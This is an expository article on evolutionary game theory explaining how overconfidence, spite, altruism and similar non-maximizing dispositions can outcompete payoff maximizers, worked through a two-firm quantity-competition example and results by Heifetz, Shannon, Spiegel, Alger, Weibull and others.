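# When Non-Maximizing Dispositions Beat Payoff Maximization under Competition

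## How can an agent that misjudges its own payoff end up earning more?

A non-maximizing disposition is a lasting tendency, such as overconfidence, spite or stubbornness, that makes an agent choose something other than what would earn it the most, given what everyone else is doing. Economists and biologists study these dispositions because they persist in many models and take over in some. This is puzzling because a tendency to earn less should die out if earning more is what keeps a firm in business or lets an animal leave offspring.

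These models distinguish an agent's true payoff from its subjective preferences, which textbook economics usually treats as the same. The true payoff is what the agent actually earns, whether money, profit or offspring, and it determines whether the agent's type spreads. The subjective preferences are the goals and beliefs the agent acts on. A payoff maximizer is an agent whose preferences and beliefs match its true payoff.

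### The argument from survival

The best-known argument for expecting payoff maximizers to win comes from the American economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. As Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004) summarize it in *What to Maximize if You Must*, firms that fail to maximize profit lose out to more profitable rivals and leave the market, even if no firm tries to maximize anything or knows its own costs. Friedman used the argument in 1953 to defend treating firms as if they maximized profit, regardless of how their managers actually make decisions.

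In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) claimed only that surviving firms make positive profits, which need not be the largest possible. Survival depends on a firm's position relative to its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of the travelers chose wisely. Other firms then copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common.

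The gasoline stations in that story stay where they are no matter who comes down the road, but when a few firms compete, each adjusts to the kind of rival it faces. A firm that misjudges its market may therefore face weaker competition than one that judges it correctly. It earns more overall if it gains more from the weaker competition than it loses from the mistake, and an example with two firms is enough to calculate both.

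### Two firms, one of them overconfident

Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each decides how many units to make without seeing the other's decision, and the price is then 12 minus their total output. If the first firm makes x units and the second makes y, the first earns x(12 − x − y).

If the first firm's managers expect the second firm to make y units, their most profitable output, called the best reply to y, is (12 − y)/2. The best reply is 6 when y is 0 and 3 when y is 6. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of outputs that are best replies to each other, so neither firm could gain by changing its output alone. In this market's only Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16.

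Now suppose the first firm's managers wrongly believe that the 12 is 15. This kind of overconfidence is called overestimation, because they overrate their prospects. (In the other kind, overprecision, people overrate the accuracy of their information.) The rival knows both the true number and the managers' error. The overconfident firm's reply to any y is now (15 − y)/2, 1.5 units more than before, while the rival still follows (12 − x)/2. The only outputs that satisfy both rules are x = 6 and y = 3. The price drops to 3, the overconfident firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9.

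The overconfident managers expected a price of 6 and a profit of 36, so the result disappoints them, but it still beats the 16 they would have earned with a correct belief. They keep this advantage only if the error lasts, because managers who looked at the price and corrected their estimate of 15 would go back to producing 4 units and earning 16.

Heifetz and colleagues distinguish a disposition's direct effect, through the agent's own behaviour, from its indirect effect, through the behaviour of others. The direct effect of making 6 units, if the rival still made 4, would be to lower the price to 2 and the first firm's profit by 4, to 12. The indirect effect is that the rival cuts its output from 4 to 3, which raises the price by 1 on each of the 6 units, a gain of 6. The first firm therefore earns 2 more overall.

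Small errors are an even better bargain. A firm that believes the number is 12.3 makes 4.2 units, and its rival makes 3.9. The direct loss is 0.04 and the indirect gain is 0.42. An output of 4 was already the best reply to 4, and close to the top of a hill a short step sideways costs almost no height, while the rival's cut is proportional to the step. In general, an overestimate of t changes the firm's profit to

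16 + (4/3)t − (2/9)t².

The firm's profit peaks at t = 3 and returns to 16 at t = 6, so a firm that believes the figure is 18 gains nothing and one that believes it is 20 loses. A general theorem by Heifetz and colleagues uses the same reasoning about small steps and covers almost every game in which actions vary continuously.

The peak falls at 3 because that much overconfidence leads the firm to produce what it would choose if it could openly fix its output before its rival chose. In that case, it would know that the rival replies to an output of x with (12 − x)/2, so it would pick the x that makes x(6 − x/2) largest. That is 6, and the rival would then produce 3. The extra profit from going first is the first-mover advantage, and the overconfident firm gets all of it even though both firms choose at the same time. No other belief could earn the firm more, because the rival always follows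 its reply rule, and outputs of 6 and 3 give the firm the highest profit possible under that rule.

The rival produces less because the two outputs are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one side does more, the other's best reply is to do less. With strategic complements, the other's best reply is to do more as well. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) distinguished the two by whether more aggressive play by one firm lowers or raises its competitors' marginal profit, which is what they gain from being slightly more aggressive themselves. They found that either case can occur whether firms compete on price or on quantity.

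Heifetz and colleagues use a slightly more general market, in which each unit the rival makes lowers a firm's price by an amount b. The market above is the edge case b = 1. If b is negative, the outputs are complements, meaning each firm's sales help the other's. Overestimation pays again, because the rival responds by making more, which raises the firm's price. If b is zero, neither firm responds to the other, so the error only lowers profit. A firm alone in this market should make 6 units and earn 36. If it believes the 12 is 15, it makes 7.5 and earns 33.75. Friedman's argument holds in this case. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, likewise draw as their first lesson from the literature that payoff maximizers do better than anyone who behaves differently when an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and agents perceive their situation correctly.

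An agent with accurate beliefs can get the same effect if it doesn't aim to maximize its own payoff. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes two people fishing in a shared lake, where one person's effort lowers the other's return. Two payoff maximizers each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful newcomer, who knows all the facts but subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own when deciding, puts in about 4.52. The maximizer it meets cuts its effort to about 3.87, and the newcomer earns about 16.02. That tiny advantage is enough for the newcomer's type to spread. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, pointed out that an owner can deliberately create a similar effect by hiring a manager with different preferences.

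### When both firms are overconfident

If both firms believe the 12 is 15, and each knows what the other believes, each makes 5 units. The price is 2 and each earns 10. With the first firm's profit listed first, the four possible pairings look like this:

| | Second firm believes 12 | Second firm believes 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm believes 12** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **First firm believes 15** | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

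Against a rival that believes 12, the overconfident firm earns 18 where an accurate one would earn 16. Against a rival that believes 15, it earns 10 where an accurate one would earn 9. Overconfidence pays in both cases, yet two overconfident firms earn less than two accurate ones. That makes the table a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individual advantage leading to a result that is worse for everyone involved. (Buyers do well out of it, with 10 units at a price of 2 where they used to get 8 at a price of 4.)

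Firms don't choose their beliefs here, so some other process has to move them from one cell to another. The usual assumption is payoff-monotonic selection, which means any process in which types with a higher average true payoff grow relative to the others. Heifetz and colleagues mention several ways this could happen. Successful agents may have more descendants, attract imitators, or take part in a larger share of all business.

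In a large population of firms that meet in random pairs, if a share e are overconfident and believe 15, they earn 18 − 8e on average, while the accurate firms earn 16 − 7e. The gap, 2 − e, is always positive, so the overconfident type grows from any starting share until it is the only one left. As its share rises from near zero to one, the average profit per firm falls from about 16 to 10. Success under this kind of selection depends on doing better than current rivals, which is close to what Alchian had said about real competitors. Selection can therefore lower profits across the population.

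A type is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a few newcomers of another type cannot displace it. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973. If the two beliefs in the table are the only options, the belief in 15 is stable, because a lone accurate firm among overconfident ones earns 9 while they earn 10. The belief in 12 is not stable, because a lone overconfident firm among accurate ones earns 18 while they earn 16.

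If firms can hold any belief, 15 is slightly too high. It was the best error against an accurate rival, but an overconfident rival cuts its output from a higher starting point. In a population of 15s, a newcomer that believes 14.25 would earn 10.125, more than the 15s earn against each other. No newcomer can beat a belief of 14.4, at which each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. Selection in this market therefore settles on a belief well above the accurate one, though firms earn more there than in the worst cell of the table.

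### Being bound, and being seen to be bound

The idea that an agent can benefit from having its options restricted is older than any of these models. Commitment means being bound to a course of action in a way that others can see and must take into account. The American economist Thomas Schelling made commitment central to the study of bargaining.

In Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a buyer wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay only $16,000 but can't convince the seller that he would refuse to pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer profits from the bet even though all it does to his own payoffs is make some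 outcomes worse.

The overconfident firm's belief does much the same job as the bet. The firm cannot be talked down to 4 units because its managers think that 4 units would be a mistake. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which reprints the essay as a chapter, concludes more broadly that being visibly rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. Even real ignorance can help if the opponent recognizes it and allows for it. This depends on the two sides having some interest in common. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, such ignorance doesn't help, and moving first never helps if the players are rational and fully informed. The two firms share an interest in avoiding a glut. Their combined profit is 32 when both are accurate, 27 when one is overconfident and 20 when both are. The accurate firm cuts its output partly to keep the price from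 falling further.

Schelling also described two ways commitment can fail. If buyer and seller each make a binding offer before hearing from the other, they may be stuck with incompatible positions and no sale. The pair of overconfident firms earning 10 each is a milder version of this problem. Commitment also fails if the other side can't see it and understand it, in which case Schelling called it "a needless surrender of flexibility". He imagined a population in which some people treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding and the rest do not. Those who treat the words as binding have the advantage if everyone knows who they are.

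That condition is observability, meaning how reliably others can tell an agent's disposition before they act. Suppose the two-firm market has none. One firm believes 15, and its rival, assuming it faces an ordinary competitor, makes 4 units as usual. The overconfident firm makes (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5 units. The price is 2.5, so the firm earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned with an accurate belief. The error still reduces its profit directly, and the rival no longer makes up for that loss by producing less.

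The rival does even worse, with a profit of 10. This matters if selection compares the two firms, for instance when a shrinking market will force the less profitable one to close. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, raised this problem for Friedman's argument. A firm with market power can give up some of its own profit and hurt its competitors more, which lowers its chances of survival but leaves them better than its competitors' chances. He called such behaviour spiteful, and it works even if competitors don't anticipate it. In a large population where the hidden error is rare, most accurate firms meet other accurate firms and earn 16, which is more than the 13.75 earned by the firm with the error.

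## How does selection act on preferences instead of actions?

In the two-firm market, selection acted on beliefs. An overconfident firm kept the same belief against every rival, but its output depended on which rival it faced. Evolutionary biologists more often model selection on actions themselves. In their standard models, an animal inherits a strategy and plays it against any opponent it meets.

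Selection on outputs keeps the market at 4 units per firm, where payoff maximizers would have put it, while selection on beliefs moved the same market to 4.8. Suppose each firm inherits an output and can't adjust it. In a population of firms that all make 4 units, a newcomer that makes 6 meets a rival that still makes 4, so it earns 12 while the others earn 16. No other output would do better than 4, because 4 is the best reply to 4. Alger points out that, in general, a population with an evolutionarily stable strategy behaves as if its members were maximizing their true payoff.

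Economists call selection on preferences or beliefs the indirect evolutionary approach. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced it in 1992, and Alger and Weibull trace the name to a 1998 paper by Güth and Hartmut Kliemt. In these models, agents start with subjective preferences inherited from their parents or copied from someone successful. They meet, usually in random pairs, and play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences. The modeller then counts only what each agent earned, leaving out any pride, satisfaction or guilt that influenced the choice. Types that earned more on average make up a larger share of the next round, and the process repeats.

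The equilibrium step assumes that behaviour settles down much faster than preferences change. Sandholm (2000) built this assumption into his model in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*. If the same two firms face each other for many months, they can reach the equilibrium without working it out in advance, because each only has to respond to what its rival made last month. Suppose both begin at 4 units and one of them believes the figure is 15. The overconfident firm raises its output to 5.5, the accurate firm replies with 3.25, the overconfident firm goes to 5.875, and the two outputs approach 6 and 3. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, use this kind of adjustment to defend the equilibrium assumption when agents don't know each other's preferences at first.

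### Revenge and conscience

Güth and Yaari wanted to explain why people reciprocate even when it leaves them worse off. In their two-player game, each player knew the other's preferences, and the wish to reciprocate was evolutionarily stable. A small bargaining game in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) illustrates why.

A proposer has 20 coins to divide and can offer a responder either 10 coins or 1. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about coins accepts either offer. A vengeful responder rejects the offer of 1 coin because he values the enjoyment of turning down an insult more than the coin.

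If proposers can tell the two kinds of responder apart, they offer 1 coin to the one who will take it and 10 to the vengeful one. The vengeful responder's enjoyment of revenge doesn't count towards his true payoff, but the 10 coins do. He never has to give up a coin for revenge, because nobody offers him just 1. Both types behave alike as proposers, so the vengeful type earns more overall and spreads.

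Real bargainers often behave this way. Huck and Oechssler cite pooled results from three earlier studies in which 43% of proposers offered an equal split, and responders rejected more than half of the offers below a quarter of the total. But they doubt that people can usually recognize a vengeful responder, since every responder gains by looking like one.

Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, examined the puzzle of why victims take revenge when the damage is already done. He showed that newcomers with an incentive to retaliate can still be more successful than others, and extended the analysis to players who are unsure of each other's incentives.

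A conscience can benefit its owner for the same reason as a taste for revenge. In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt study a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. Suppose that if she refuses, she keeps 0.5 and he gets nothing. If she trusts him, he can either reward her, which gives her 1 and him 0.6, or exploit her, which gives her nothing and him 1. A conscience reduces the value he places on exploiting her from 1 to 1 − m, so he prefers to reward her if m is more than 0.4.

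Berninghaus and colleagues set m back to zero when they count success, because it measures a feeling and not a material loss. If a woman can see whether a man has a conscience, she deals only with a man who has one. A man with a conscience then earns 0.6 and a man without one earns 0, although either could get 1 by exploiting a woman who trusted him.

In both games the disposition controls the last move, which cannot change what the other player has already done. A payoff maximizer would therefore take the coin or exploit the trust. The other player knows this and acts accordingly, so the maximizer ends up with little.

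### How much to care about the other side

Revenge and conscience are all or nothing in these games. Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, looked at a disposition that comes in degrees. Two agents choose levels of effort, a₁ and a₂, and the first agent's true payoff is

a₁(k·a₂ + m − a₁).

The second agent's payoff is the same with the efforts swapped. The parameter m is the basic return on effort, and k measures how much one agent's effort raises or lowers the return on the other's. The efforts are strategic complements if k is positive, as in teamwork, and strategic substitutes if k is negative. The two-firm market is the case with m = 12 and k = −1.

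Each agent tries to maximize its own true payoff plus w times the other agent's. A positive weight w makes the agent altruistic, a negative one makes it spiteful, and a payoff maximizer has a weight of zero. The best reply of an agent with weight w₁ is

a₁ = (m + k(1 + w₁)a₂)/2.

The weight therefore changes how strongly the agent reacts to the other's effort, while overestimation raises m without changing the strength of that reaction.

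Which weight does selection settle on? Suppose everyone has the same weight w, and a newcomer arrives with a weight of its own, w₁. For each extra unit of effort the newcomer puts in, the resident it meets changes its effort by k(1 + w)/2. Call this response r. The newcomer's true payoff is highest at the effort that allows for r, where

m + k·a₂ − 2a₁ + k·r·a₁ = 0.

The newcomer doesn't calculate r, however. It follows its own preferences, which lead it to the effort where

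m + k·a₂ − 2a₁ + k·w₁·a₂ = 0.

These conditions differ only in their last terms. For the residents' weight to be stable, a newcomer must be unable to do better than to behave as they do. In that case a₁ equals a₂, and the conditions agree only if the weight is equal to r. Setting w = k(1 + w)/2 gives

w = k/(2 − k).

At this weight, an agent cares about the other's payoff exactly as much as the other responds to its effort.

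Bester and Güth allowed only weights from 0 to 1, so they concluded that pure self-interest was stable for negative k. Two papers from 2000, Bolle's *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?* and an article by Alex Possajennikov, showed that this conclusion depended on excluding negative weights, which represent spite. When they are allowed, the formula holds for both signs of k.

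When m = 1, the stable weight is 1/3 for k = 0.5 and −1/3 for k = −1. The table shows what an agent earns in each kind of meeting.

| | k = 0.5 (altruists have weight 1/3) | k = −1 (spiteful agents have weight −1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer meets maximizer** | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| **Altruist or spiteful agent meets maximizer** | 0.446 | 0.120 |
| **Maximizer meets altruist or spiteful agent** | 0.465 | 0.090 |
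| **Altruist meets altruist, or spiteful agent meets spiteful agent** | 0.469 | 0.094 |

A lone altruist among maximizers earns 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 maximizers earn with each other. A lone maximizer among altruists earns 0.465, slightly less than the 0.469 altruists earn with each other. Altruism therefore spreads when it is rare, and maximizers can't invade when it is common. The same is true of spite in the other column.

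A maximizer that meets an altruist puts in less effort than the altruist and earns more, 0.465. But in a large population hardly any maximizers meet an altruist, so their average stays close to 0.444. If selection compared only the two members of a pair, as in Schaffer's case of two firms competing in a shrinking market, the altruist would lose. Alger and Weibull also stress that altruists don't need to meet each other to start spreading. A rare altruist gains because maximizers work harder when paired with it.

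Selection for altruism leaves the population richer. Once everyone is altruistic, each agent earns 0.469, compared with 0.444 when everyone was a maximizer. Selection for spite leaves the population poorer, as selection for overconfidence does. Once everyone is spiteful, each agent earns 0.094, compared with 0.111 under maximizing. In the units of the two-firm market, spite raises each firm's output from 4 to 4.5 and cuts its profit from 16 to 13.5.

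Even with complements, selection produces less altruism than would be best for everyone. If all agents gave the other's payoff the same weight as their own, each would earn 0.5, more than they earn at the weight selection favors. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) shows more generally that when the equilibrium is stable, making everyone more altruistic never lowers the group's total payoff. But perfect altruism would not last, because a newcomer with a weight of 1/3 would earn 0.52 in that population, while the altruist it met would earn only 0.45.

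Alger describes an extension of the rule to a wide range of symmetric games with smooth payoffs and a single equilibrium for each pair of agents. Selection favours altruism when the agents' actions are complements and spite when they are substitutes. An altruist shifts its action in whichever direction helps the other agent. With complements, the other agent responds by shifting its action in the same direction, which helps the altruist in return. With substitutes, it shifts the opposite way, which harms the altruist, so a spiteful agent does better. In the fishing example, k is −0.5 and the stable weight is −0.2. The newcomer with a weight of −0.5 could invade a population of maximizers, but agents with milder spite would later replace it.

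Biologists studying negotiation between animals arrived at similar mathematics without using preferences. In a model by McNamara, Gasson and Houston, each animal inherits a rule for adjusting its effort to its partner's last effort, and the pair adjust until their efforts settle. Alger shows that an altruist's best reply in Bester and Güth's game is a rule of this form. Unlike selection on actions, selection on preferences changes how an agent responds to others, and therefore what others can expect if they press it or yield.

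### A theorem about almost every game

Heifetz and colleagues proved a theorem about games and dispositions in general. It addresses the concern that theorists may have chosen their games to get the answer, since each disposition so far has come with a game that suits it.

In their set-up, an agent acts on its true payoff plus a distortion of degree t. An agent with degree zero is a payoff maximizer. Positive and negative degrees might stand for altruism and spite, or for overestimation and underestimation. They proved that, for almost every combination of a game and a family of distortions, an agent whose rival is a payoff maximizer earns more with some nonzero degree than with a degree of zero. They also proved that under any payoff-monotonic selection, apart from some badly behaved mathematical cases, the population does not converge to payoff maximizers alone.

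The proof starts from the direct and indirect effects of a distortion. For a very small one, the change in an agent's true payoff is

When a small change in a player's preferences leads to changes in both its own action and its rival's, the player's payoff changes by approximately (effect of its own action on its payoff × change in its own action) + (effect of the rival's action on its payoff × change in the rival's action).

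The first product is zero because a payoff maximizer already plays its best reply. The second is normally not zero, because the rival doesn't choose its action to maximize this agent's payoff.

In the two-firm market, a firm that overestimates by t loses (4/9)t² directly but gains (4/3)t + (2/9)t² because its rival cuts output. The gain is much larger than the loss when the error is small, because t² shrinks much faster than t. At t = 0.01, the gain is about 300 times the loss.

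The distortion also has to go in the right direction. A firm that underestimates the 12 by 3 makes only 2 units, its rival expands to 5, and the firm earns 10. The theorem allows distortions in either direction, so it guarantees only that one direction helps.

The proof that the population does not converge to payoff maximizers is by contradiction. If it did converge, almost every rival would eventually be a maximizer. Against such rivals, agents with a small distortion in the right direction earn more than maximizers do, so their share would grow relative to the maximizers' share, which contradicts the convergence. The argument requires that some agents with that distortion exist at the start, and Heifetz and colleagues assume that the starting population contains every degree of distortion.

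The exceptions to "almost every" are games in which the indirect effect is exactly zero, for instance because neither firm's sales affect the other's price. They are rare in the same technical sense that a number drawn at random from a range is almost never exactly zero, and a slight change to the game is enough to make the effect nonzero.

The advantage can still be small. Suppose each unit the rival makes lowers the firm's price by only 0.1, instead of by 1 as in the original market. Two accurate firms now earn about 32.65 each. The best overestimate is about 0.03, and it adds roughly 0.0002 to the firm's profit. The theorem still applies here, but luck could easily outweigh such a small difference. So although Friedman's argument for payoff maximization is exactly right in almost no market, it may be a good approximation where each firm has little effect on its rivals.

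### Which dispositions win, and whether maximizers die out

The theorem does not identify the winning disposition, which depends on the game and the available distortions. In the companion paper, Heifetz and colleagues find it by treating the degree of distortion as a strategy and eliminating the degrees that always do worse than some other degree.

Suppose that firms in the two-firm market can underestimate or overestimate the 12 by up to 4, so their errors range from −4 to 4. Against a rival whose error is t, the most profitable error is 3 − t/4, which is never below 2. A firm with an error below 2 therefore earns less than a firm with an error of 2 against every possible rival, and its type dies out. Accurate firms, whose error is zero, disappear at this stage. The surviving errors are between 2 and 4. Against these rivals, the most profitable error is between 2 and 2.5, so errors above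 2.5 die out as well. The range keeps narrowing until only 2.4 is left, which is the belief in 14.4 from the earlier example.

This result is stronger than evolutionary stability, which would show only that a population with an error of 2.4 could resist newcomers. Elimination also shows that a population with some other mix of beliefs will converge to that error. With the same method, Heifetz and colleagues found that weights on the other player's payoff converge to k/(2 − k) when k is nonzero and between −0.4 and 0.5.

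The outcome still depends on which distortions firms can have. Firms in this market end up earning 11.52 each if they differ only in how much they overestimate demand, and 13.5 each if they differ only in spite. Neither type can invade a population of the other, so if these were the only two types, whichever became common first would stay common. A lone overestimator among spiteful firms would earn about 13.31, less than their 13.5, and a lone spiteful firm among overestimators would earn about 11.40, less than their 11.52.

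Other games can favour underestimation. Heifetz and colleagues give a rule for which bias selection favours, based on whether the other's action helps or hurts and whether the actions are complements or substitutes. In the two-firm market, more output by the rival hurts and the outputs are substitutes, so a firm gains by appearing set on a high output. When two neighbours maintain the same flood wall, each one's work helps the other, but the more one does, the less the other needs to do. A neighbour who overrates the value of working on the wall does more, and the other does less. Selection here favours people who underrate it, because their neighbours do more to compensate.

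Payoff maximizers do not always vanish as they did in the two-firm market. The theorem rules out only convergence to a population made up entirely of maximizers, so they may survive alongside other types. Alger and Weibull describe such a mixture in a contest where each agent either fights or yields. Two fighters lose 1 each, a fighter who meets a yielder gets 4 and leaves the yielder with 0, and two yielders get 2 each. Among themselves, maximizers fight two-thirds of the time and earn 2/3 on average. An agent who visibly wants to fight whatever happens gets 4 from any maximizer, because the maximizer recognizes this preference and yields. As agents who always want to fight spread, they meet each other more often and lose 1 each time. Their share stabilizes at 10/13 of the population, where both types earn an average of 2/13, far less than the 2/3 that maximizers earned on their own.

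Konrad (2002), in *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, found that when altruistic and envious people are the only types, a particular mix of the two is evolutionarily stable, and a population with that mix does better than one made up of narrowly rational people.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires actions that vary continuously, so it does not cover the contest between fighters and yielders. When there are only a few actions, a small distortion usually changes nobody's choice, so it does not directly reduce the agent's payoff or affect rivals. In one such game, two agents get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. In a population of maximizers who all choose A, everyone already gets the highest possible payoff, so no newcomer can do better.

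Maximizers are more vulnerable when they get a poor outcome with each other. In a prisoner's dilemma they always defect, and in Alger and Weibull's example they earn 1 each. Newcomers whose preferences lead them to cooperate with each other but defect against maximizers earn 1 from maximizers and 2 from their own kind. The newcomers earn more on average from the start, without changing anyone else's behavior. This advantage differs from the one in the theorem because it depends on newcomers sometimes meeting each other.

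The theorem also requires payoffs that change smoothly with actions, and equilibria in which agents choose definite actions instead of randomizing. Those actions can't be at the edge of what is possible, since an agent already at a limit may not change its action when its preferences shift slightly. Each equilibrium must also be isolated from the others. Many repeated games with no fixed end have a range of equilibria, so a small change in preferences could lead to several different behaviours, some good for the agent and some bad, and the theory does not determine which.

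The results also assume that all the competing agents act on preferences of the kind under study. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* objects that the results can fail once agents with other kinds of strategies can enter. Another assumption is that agents can see each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which maximizers fail to take over even though agents see these preferences only imperfectly, but they also cite several models in which payoff maximization is stable when preferences are completely hidden.

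## Does the advantage survive when rivals cannot see the disposition?

If nobody can see dispositions, the advantage usually disappears, because rivals no longer make room for an overconfident firm.

Suppose firms in the two-firm market meet once, in random pairs, and know how common each belief is but not which one their rival holds. Every firm then plans for the average output in the population, m. An accurate firm makes (12 − m)/2 units. A firm that believes the 12 is 15 makes 1.5 units more and earns 2.25 less on average, whatever m is. If everybody believes 15, each firm makes 5 units and earns 10, while an accurate newcomer makes 3.5 and earns 12.25. It would earn only 9 if its rivals could see that it was accurate, because they would raise their output to 6. With beliefs hidden, accurate firms spread from any starting share, and the market returns to 4 units per firm.

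Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, extended this reasoning well beyond one market. They studied payoff-monotonic selection in a population whose members interact in subgroups. They found that when preferences are hidden, self-interested preferences can recover from small disturbances in essentially any standard setting, and in many settings take over from any starting mix. Both results require a large number of subgroups.

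That requirement matters because of the relative advantage that Schaffer described. A hidden overestimate of t lowers the firm's own profit by t²/4, but it lowers its rival's profit by 2t if the rival keeps making 4 units. In a population of ten pairs, the rival's loss lowers the average profit of the other 19 firms by 2t/19. The overconfident firm therefore ends up ahead of that average if its error is below about 0.42. With 500 pairs, the error would have to be below about 0.008.

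Ely and Yilankaya (2001) found that when preferences are hidden, selection leads behaviour to a Nash equilibrium of the true game, in which each player's goal is its true payoff. In *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, Tu and Juang (2018) explain that other outcomes don't last because a payoff maximizer can enter and do better, and the others can't single it out and adjust to it.

Agents with unusual preferences can still survive if they end up behaving as maximizers would. In the bargaining game with 20 coins, a proposer who can't recognize vengeful responders has to make everyone the same offer. If more than 9 in 19 responders are vengeful, the proposer earns more by offering 10 coins than by offering 1. The vengeful responders then have nothing to reject and earn as much as the others, but no more. Whenever a proposer does try offering 1 coin, the vengeful responders reject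 it and lose a coin that an ordinary responder would have kept. If fewer than 9 in 19 are vengeful, proposers offer everyone 1 coin and the vengeful responders get nothing.

### Being seen some of the time

Many real cases lie between full visibility and none. Suppose an overconfident firm meets accurate rivals, each of which sees its belief with probability p, and that the firm knows when a rival has seen it. If the rival hasn't, an overestimate of t earns 16 − t²/4. If the rival has, it earns 16 + (4/3)t − (2/9)t², as before. On average, the error pays if p is greater than

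9t/(48 + t).

This threshold is about 0.53 for the firm that believes 15 and about 0.06 for a firm that believes 12.3, so a probability of 0.1 is more than enough for the second firm. Small errors need little visibility because they reduce the firm's payoff only slightly compared with what it gains from the rival's response.

The thresholds are higher if the firm can't tell whether its rival has seen its belief. It must then choose a single output for both cases. For a firm that believes 15, the threshold is a probability of about 0.61.

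Heifetz and colleagues (2007) worked out where selection leads when firms see each other's beliefs in a fixed fraction p of encounters. In the two-firm market, their formula gives a long-run overestimate of 24p/(9 + p). The table compares this overestimate with the most profitable error for a lone newcomer among accurate firms.

| Probability of being seen | Best error for a lone newcomer | Newcomer's average profit | Error that selection settles on | Profit once every firm has that error |
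|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 16.02 | 0.26 | 15.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 16.47 | 1.26 | 13.96 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 2.4 | 11.52 |

Accurate beliefs win outright only if firms never see each other's beliefs. If the probability of seeing them is 0.1, a newcomer with inaccurate beliefs gains only about 0.02 on a profit of 16, which ordinary luck could easily outweigh. If selection did run its course, every firm would earn about 0.37 less.

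The same formula applies if firms see each other's beliefs whenever they compete but have no rival in the remaining encounters, because an error costs the same whether the rival can't see it or there is no rival. For the belief in 15, that cost is 2.25.

Rivals can also respond to a disposition they know only through the behavior it produces. If the two firms in the earlier example meet every month, the overconfident firm, which believes the figure is 15, earns only 13.75 in the first month but 17.875 in the second, because its rival has seen its high output and cut its own. The rival doesn't need to know why the other firm produces so much. After three months the overconfident firm has earned 48.5 in total, slightly more than the 48 an accurate firm would have earned. The results on hidden preferences therefore apply best to brief or anonymous encounters.

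Firms may also observe a rival's bias imperfectly. In an example from *What to Maximize if You Must*, Heifetz and colleagues let each firm receive a reading of its rival's bias that is off by a random amount, up to a fixed maximum. Selection still doesn't bring the population to accurate beliefs. The maximum matters because if readings are never off by more than 1, an accurate firm can't produce a reading of 1.2, so a firm with that reading must be biased. When biases were also limited to a large enough range, they found that the population settled on the same overconfidence as with perfect observation.

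They could not generalize this example into a theorem like the one for visible preferences, because games where players observe preferences imperfectly, like many repeated games, typically have a range of equilibria close together.

### The secret handshake

Overconfident firms face a different danger when visibility is good. The calculations so far allowed firms to differ only in how far they misjudge demand. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed every possible preference over a game's outcomes. They studied symmetric two-player games with a limited number of actions, in which each player sees the other's preferences with probability p and otherwise knows only how common each type is.

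When players always see each other's dispositions (p = 1), a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other action would earn more if both players chose it. When they never see them (p = 0), a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Strict Nash equilibria, in which a player who changes its action does worse, are always stable in this case.

The efficiency result depends on the secret handshake, an idea from Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). In the earlier game with actions A and B, a population in which everyone chooses B is stuck at 1 each, because anyone who tries A alone gets nothing. Suppose newcomers arrive who can show a sign without lowering their payoff. They choose A with anyone who shows the sign and B with everyone else, so they earn 1 from the residents, just as the residents do, and 2 from each other. When agents can see each other's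 preferences, those preferences can serve as the sign.

Mutual overconfidence is exposed to the same kind of invasion. In a population of firms whose estimate is 14.4, each makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. No firm with a different estimate can do better, but a newcomer that simply aims to match its rival's output can invade. Against a resident, the only equilibrium has both firms making 4.8 units, so the newcomer also earns 11.52. Two such newcomers can settle on any output as long as they match. If they settle on 3 units each, the price is 6 and each earns 18, the most each firm can earn when two firms in this market share the profit equally.

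Payoff maximizers are vulnerable to the same newcomers, who would earn 16 from them and 18 from each other. Once the matching firms are common and make 3 units each, no other type can displace them by being tougher, because they match whatever a challenger makes and two firms with equal outputs never earn more than 18 each.

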